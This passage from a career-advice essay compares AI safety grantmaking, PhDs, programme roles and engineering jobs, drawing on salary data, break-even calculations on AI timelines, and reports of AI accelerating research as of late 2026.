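Cotra meant to write independently afterwards, but she returned to help Emily Oehlsen, the new head of the funder's work on global catastrophic risks. Oehlsen gave her questions that fitted into larger projects and then used the answers. Cotra noticed that she was working more than before her break and that it felt easier. She also realised that she had been lonely for almost her whole time at Open Philanthropy, including the years when she did the research that made her well known.

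In *I'm never satisfied*, Cotra describes leaving her employer of more than nine years for METR. Her manager expected many of the roughly 45 people on the AI team to worry about her departure, but the first farewell message that came to her mind said she was leaving because she had failed, year after year, to find a way to be useful. She had moved between research, hiring, operations and grantmaking without building anything that lasted two years. At METR she wrote with a co-author who was always available, and "had never realized working could be so easy," but her doubts returned when the project ended.

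Grantmaking is not to blame for all of this, since she describes the same cycle of enthusiasm and despair in every kind of work she has tried. Her account still changes how her 2023 answer reads. The freedom to make her own career gave her an excellent reputation but was also very hard on someone who says she needs structure and constant conversation.

Mostly research careers like the one she had at Coefficient are now harder to find there. Joe Carlsmith's research team wound down in the second half of 2025 as its members took other jobs, which left the funder with little capacity for pure research in its work on catastrophic risks.

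### Feedback and promotion

A PhD student knows roughly what to produce. Reviewers may reject a paper for bad reasons, but they have to explain their decision, and a published paper is useful wherever the student goes next. Engineers find out quickly whether their code runs, and programme managers can count how many of their participants find jobs. Grantmakers can count the money they give away, but that is a poor measure of success because a careless grantmaker could give away more.

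Cotra listed making decisions with fairly quick consequences among the benefits of the job, whereas Brewer warns that feedback is slow and uncertain. They seem to be describing different results. A grantmaker can see within months whether a new organisation has opened an office and hired good people, but may not learn for many years, if ever, whether its work made a disaster less likely. In the meantime, they have to rely on the opinions of colleagues, who may share the same mistaken assumptions.

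Large funders have a career ladder. In its 2025 advert, Open Philanthropy described three grades of technical grantmaker. People in the lowest grade mainly investigate grants. People in the middle grade, who typically have two to four years in AI safety, also develop strategy for particular areas and look after the largest grantees. The highest grade usually requires five years or more and can involve managing other grantmakers and a significant share of the budget. Promotion depends partly on years of experience and partly on how much responsibility a person can take on.

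But the technical team was too small to have many senior posts. Brewer says that, apart from promotion within the funder, the next steps are less clear than in research or policy. A change of strategy can also eliminate a job. Muehlhauser said in Open Philanthropy's 2023 question session that he had put off hiring for several years because priorities kept shifting and he did not want to recruit people into roles that might disappear. He later decided this had been a mistake because the team had far more work than it could do. His concern for the people he might have hired was still reasonable.

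### Power over friends

AI safety is a small field, and grantmakers often know the people who want their money. Brewer found the change in status jarring. A grantmaker might go for a walk with a friend and discover partway through that the friend is pitching a project. Acquaintances also have new reasons to care what the grantmaker thinks of them, and some may hold a junior employee responsible for decisions the employee could not change. Brewer says preparation can prevent most of the worst situations, and that Open Philanthropy had policies to help.

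An organisation's staff may lose their jobs if a funder doesn't renew its grant. Hazell found it especially hard to turn people down when nobody had time to examine their proposals properly, because they might have had good ideas. Programme staff reject far more people, but they are usually refusing strangers a few months' training. Professors have similar power over the students they supervise. Most engineers can avoid such decisions until they become managers.

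Grantmakers need to be careful even with casual remarks. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants may change a plan to suit a grantmaker's passing thought because they assume the money depends on it. Grantmakers also get little feedback, and they have to discount some of the praise. Hazell met some dishonest people, though fewer than he had expected.

A grantmaker who took part in the 2023 session said many people they knew found the work more stressful than other jobs in effective altruism. The reasons included manipulation by applicants and a constant sense of being behind. Cotra replied that she felt much of this too, but had found research more stressful. She thought the job would be a bad fit for someone too attached to clean, perfectly justified answers. Brewer gives a similar warning about people who struggle to stop working, because there is always another founder to call. Brewer works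 roughly normal hours and has not felt pressure to do more.

### Entering the field after another career

For many people, making their own path becomes difficult before their first job in AI safety. In one study, researchers interviewed 18 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields including technology, law, government and communications. They also interviewed seven people who led or recruited for AI safety organisations. Thirteen of the 18 professionals said that entering the field was the most complicated career change they had ever made.

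Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. For a job managing a small team, one went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total. Seven came to feel they could not keep trying. Five had started their own projects instead.

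Candidates often couldn't tell whether an employer had rejected them for lack of skill, a poor explanation of their experience or bad timing. Some employers also asked about events and programmes that mainly people already in the community attend. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it had so many applicants that it gave personal feedback only to those who reached the last stage, and that its process often took two or three months.

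Employers have reasons to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A long test may therefore help the employer choose, but the applicants do most of the work. The researchers give the example of 500 people each spending four hours on an application for one job. Even if nine in ten of them let an AI system write a careless application instead, the other 50 would spend 200 hours in total, and at most one would be hired.

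The study probably makes the change look harder than it is for most people. Many interviewees had responded to the researchers' earlier article about hiring problems, which would have attracted people with complaints. The researchers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking, and they did not interview people of similar experience who had moved into other fields. Their findings also cover AI safety as a whole, so they don't show that funders are harder to join than research groups. Still, someone applying for a PhD can look up the deadline and requirements, which these professionals often could not do.

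### Five years of pay

A career change costs less when the new job pays well. The table compares five years of pay before tax, assuming no annual rises. The grantmaking figures come from Open Philanthropy's 2025 advert, and the programme figures come from the base salaries Kairos offered generalists in 2026. Stipends and engineers' salaries vary widely, so those two rows assume round numbers.

| Job | Yearly pay | Five-year total |
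|---|---|---|
| PhD student | $45,000 (assumed) | $225,000 |
| Programme role | $105,000 to $145,000 | $525,000 to $725,000 |
| Grantmaker in the lowest grade | $126,000 to $171,000 | $630,000 to $855,000 |
| Grantmaker promoted after two years | as above, then $172,000 to $234,000 | $770,000 to $1.04 million |
| Company engineer | $300,000 plus shares (assumed) | $1.5 million plus shares |

Grantmakers appear to earn more than programme staff mostly because Open Philanthropy's figures include a retirement contribution of 15%, up to $23,000 a year. Without it, the lowest grade starts at about $107,000 to $148,000, almost the same as Kairos's range. Kairos also offered more in the San Francisco Bay Area. Pay is therefore not a strong reason to choose a junior job at a funder over a programme role.

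A PhD student gives up at least $405,000 compared with the lowest-paid grantmaker. To make that up over the following ten years, the student would have to earn about $40,000 a year more than they would have without the degree. That is plausible for someone who joins an AI company and much less likely for someone who becomes a professor. People with debts or children may not be able to wait that long.

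The engineer earns $645,000 to $870,000 more than a grantmaker who stays in the lowest grade, not counting any shares. Ignoring tax, an engineer who lived on the grantmaker's pay and donated the rest could fund three or four years of someone else's work at $200,000 a year. A grantmaker directs far more money than that, but the engineer's donations would be new money for the field. If the engineer keeps the extra income, it is a personal benefit and a safety net for someone who may want to resign on principle.

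Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it set salaries so that pay would be neither the main attraction of a job nor the main reason to leave. It aimed for the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations, so that three-quarters of them would pay less for similar work. Staff in San Francisco and Washington got a little extra. It compared itself with foundations, universities and the better-paying non-profits, and deliberately left out finance and technology companies.

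A job applicant at Open Philanthropy thought its pay was too low. They pointed out that technical researchers at safety non-profits earned about $100,000 to $400,000, and that even police officers on the Bay Area's rail system could earn up to $203,000. Open Philanthropy accepted the comparison with safety researchers, moderately raised the advertised pay for its technical jobs, and planned a separate pay scale for them. By 2025 it was offering more to people with a strong technical background in AI research.

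Surveying foundations' salaries is a sensible way to set pay for a generalist who might otherwise work at a foundation, but it works less well for a machine-learning researcher with an offer from Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's staff said they could not match AI companies' salaries, and gave this as one reason to expect fewer applicants for technical grantmaking than for safety research at those companies.

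### Reducing the cost

Cotra now thinks she gave too little attention to ordinary working conditions. She told 80,000 Hours that her manager, and the two or three people she talked to most, made an enormous difference to how a job felt. Brewer's experience supports this, as Brewer had a manager who asked for Brewer's opinion before giving his own and pointed out when Brewer was deferring too much to others. An applicant should ask to speak to people who already work for the manager, and ask what would happen to the role if the manager left. A paid trial is better still, and Cotra did one at METR before she moved.

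Protected time for writing would help with both outdated knowledge and the lack of a portfolio. In its 2025 advert, Open Philanthropy listed more public writing among what a larger team could do, which suggests that its three technical grantmakers had little time for it. A candidate could ask for a written agreement to a fixed number of days each month. The funder also encouraged staff to spend time on professional development and covered the cost. Brewer has used such support for conferences and coaching, but sometimes struggled to fit them around the work.

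People can also try grantmaking without giving up another career. One option is a temporary post at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and some projects in Constellation's Astra Fellowship have also involved grantmaking. A researcher who does this keeps their technical skills and publications, and finds out whether they can bear to turn people down. However, they may judge proposals from colleagues they will work with again a few weeks later.

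## How the time left and AI automation change the comparison

A PhD student gives up pay and years of work they could have done in a job. If AI can do the student's future job before they graduate, or a disaster happens first, most of the training will be wasted. When very capable AI will arrive therefore matters most to people choosing between long training and a job they could start now.

Gleave and colleagues accept that a PhD looks unattractive to someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. If the transformation is ten years away, a student who spends five years on a PhD would have about five left to work as a research lead. Whether those five years are worth more than ten years of less skilled work depends on how much the PhD improves the person's research.

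### When a PhD breaks even

A commenter on Gleave's post suggested, as an example, that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research. Suppose it takes five years, triples the value of every later year, and produces nothing useful along the way. Suppose also that human research stops mattering after H years. Someone who starts work at once produces H years of output, and someone who does the PhD first produces 3(H − 5). The two are equal when:

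3(H − 5) = H, so H = 7.5

The PhD produces more output than the alternative only if more than 7.5 years remain. With ten years left, it produces 15 years' worth of output, compared with 10 for the alternative. With six years left, it produces 3 years' worth, compared with 6.

Many PhD students do useful research before they graduate, which shortens the time a PhD takes to break even. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made this point in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He thought a PhD was more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, although American programmes often begin with a year or two of classes. The table shows how many years must remain for a five-year PhD to break even.

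| Effect on later yearly output | Doctoral years count for nothing | They count for half a normal year | They count for four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 times | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 3 times | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |

Nobody has measured these gains. They should also be compared with what the same person would have learned in five years of work, which makes a tripling harder to believe. Another commenter on Gleave's post thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most PhDs do. If that is true for someone, a PhD never breaks even for them.

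Lawsen's main claim was that personal fit matters more to this decision than the median forecast does. The table partly supports him. If the doctoral years count for nothing, a student whose output would triple needs 7.5 years to break even, while one whose output would rise by half needs 15. That gap is as wide as many disagreements about when AI will arrive. But a student with less than five years would not finish in time, however good the fit. One reader of Lawsen's post objected on similar grounds, arguing that the standard of fit should rise as forecasts shorten and that fewer people should now do PhDs.

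### When the date is uncertain

The break-even calculation above assumes that the date AI arrives is known. A commenter on Gleave's post warned against confusing "within ten years" with "in about ten years". AI that arrives within ten years could arrive next year, and a student's training would then be wasted. It could also arrive much later than the median forecast, in which case training would be most worthwhile.

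Lawsen worked through an example using early 2023 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions. They gave a 41% chance that broadly human-level AI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding that 9% raises the first figure to 41/91, or 45%. If work after that point is worthless, a six-year delay keeps 45% of a career's value, so the delay has to make someone about 2.2 times as productive to be worthwhile. Lawsen advised readers not to take the forecasts at face value, since nobody can predict this reliably.

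The same method gives a different answer for the five-year PhD that triples output. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, a student who graduates before then can expect as many useful years as at the start of the PhD, and gets three times as much done in each. The PhD therefore raises expected output if the student has more than a one in three chance of finishing in time, which is the case when the median arrival date is more than 3.2 years away. This threshold is far below 7.5 years because a modest chance of a long career adds a lot to expected output.

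This calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever someone does it. A commenter on Lawsen's post thought early work was worth much more. The commenter argued that AI safety would probably still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived, so doing field-building work a year sooner makes it that much more valuable. Research also builds on earlier research, so ten people working for ten years should get further than a hundred people working for one. If doing work a year sooner makes it 10% to 20% more valuable, the student needs a 54% to 83% chance of finishing in time, which means the median date has to be between 5.6 and 18.5 years away.

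Lawsen replied that late work has advantages too, because researchers will know more about what the most powerful systems look like. Research leads may also become more useful as juniors who need direction join the field. And a student can leave a PhD early if AI advances faster than expected, which is easier than getting into one at short notice.

### Forecasts and AI progress in late 2026

Someone who applies for an American PhD in December 2026 would probably finish around 2032. Current AI forecasts fall well before and well after that date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of recent progress implies superintelligence within a year. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published three weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Although superintelligence and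 full automation are different milestones, a new PhD looks hopeless on Cotra's extrapolation and, if it triples a person's output, easily worthwhile on Erdil's estimate.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to which Cotra was responding, estimated how much this help speeds up the development of new models. Since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

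The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Cotra did not take part in her employer's study or see the redacted evidence. She reasoned that researchers' labour must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not supply. She very roughly estimated a factor of ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

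If that is roughly right, a safety engineer with access to a company's best internal models could do far more in a year than a PhD student using public ones. This strengthens the case for working at a company, if safety staff get a fair share of its models and computing power. But the same acceleration leaves everyone less time for safety work, and the engineer's colleagues are using it to make models more capable.

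### Senior judgement and junior work

Employers expect AI to change which skills they need. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 thought demand for junior technical workers who carry out other people's plans would fall within two to five years. They expected judgement about what to research, and skill at directing AI systems, to become more valuable. Experienced engineers can recognise and fix badly designed code written by AI, whereas junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

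Having AI run the experiments would strengthen Gleave's argument in one respect, because choosing the right experiments would matter more and a PhD that teaches judgement would bring a larger gain. That gain would disappear if AI also learned to choose good experiments before the student graduated. Someone who needs two years of training for a junior engineering job is in a worse position, because employers may have stopped filling such jobs by then. A senior engineer can start immediately and already has the skills that employers expect to keep wanting.

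These are employers' expectations, and they may be wrong. When a reader asked how well its similar 2024 report had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked but thought the predictions had been right in direction. Employers who stop training juniors may run short of experienced people later, if they still need human staff.

### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematics is an early example of how rapid AI progress can affect academic careers. In autumn 2026, three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from about 60 mostly American institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only about 9% thought they had become more likely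 to stay. Three-quarters expected AI to make tenure-track posts harder to get. Most had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), one respondent imagined a university administrator comparing $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. Some PhD students complained that their supervisors often answered questions by telling them to ask AI. If that spreads to machine learning, it will weaken Gleave's case for a PhD, which he values for its frequent feedback from an experienced mentor.

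The survey was voluntary, and its organisers do not present it as representative. It began as a questionnaire for MIT's mathematics department before spreading more widely, so worried people may have been more likely to pass it on and answer it. It measured expectations, and many respondents may stay. However, it came before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which may have made the mood worse.

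Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI safety. A computer can check a finished proof, so an AI system can make many attempts without a person judging each one. A safety researcher whose model behaves well in a test still has to ask whether it would do so in real use. The change in mathematics was also unusually abrupt. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told a panel at MIT that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous century (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*). People with PhDs in AI safety can also work for companies and non-profits, so fewer of them depend on a university post.

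Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to survive by putting more effort into judgement, communication and mentoring. They want universities to rely less on papers alone when choosing staff, and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. If employers in AI safety did the same, publications would give PhD students less of an advantage over grantmakers. Many young mathematicians dislike the future their seniors have in mind for them. DeepTech reports that more than half of those surveyed would rather leave than spend their careers explaining proofs found by AI, and some doubted that anyone would pay them to do it.

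### Whether grant and programme work will last longer

Some people who run programmes for generalists think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. They have an interest in saying so, because they recruit for those other kinds of work, but there are good reasons to take the idea seriously. A former colleague who would tell a grantmaker in confidence about an applicant's temper might not tell an AI system run by the funder. Persuading someone to leave a secure job and start an organisation may require a person they trust. Donors want a person to be accountable when a grant goes wrong. METR's evidence of rapid AI progress comes from well-specified tasks, whereas nobody can write down a clear test of who will be a good founder.

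Much of grantmaking and programme work is reading and writing, which AI can already help with, and MATS and Kairos have used it in their programme work. Trust and accountability also matter in research, especially for research leads, so they distinguish the two kinds of job less clearly than they first seem to.

AI could also reduce the need for extra grantmakers without replacing existing ones. Suppose a grantmaker spends half their time reading and writing, and the rest on calls and meetings. If AI did the reading and writing instantly, the grantmaker could handle twice as many grants, but no more. Thomas Kwa of METR has described a similar limit in programming, where other work limits the gains from faster coding. Doubling each grantmaker's capacity would still greatly reduce a shortage of grantmakers, unless the money to give away grew as quickly.

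Even if people keep making grants for longer than they keep doing research, their grants can achieve less when little time is left. A new organisation needs time to hire staff and produce results. A grantmaker who expects only three useful years should favour projects that can begin at once, and has little reason to fund PhDs. If AI does most of the research, more of the money will probably pay for computing and less for salaries. The grantmaker's main task would then be to decide which questions the AI should work on, and a former research lead may be better prepared for that than a generalist.

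There is little direct evidence about any of this. METR studied model development at one company, and MATS mostly asked about technical jobs. Neither tested AI on choosing grants or running a fellowship. A funder could test AI on choosing grants by giving an AI system only the files its staff had when they made past decisions, and comparing the system's choices with theirs. The test would have to use obscure grants, because a recent model's training data may include the outcomes of well-known ones.
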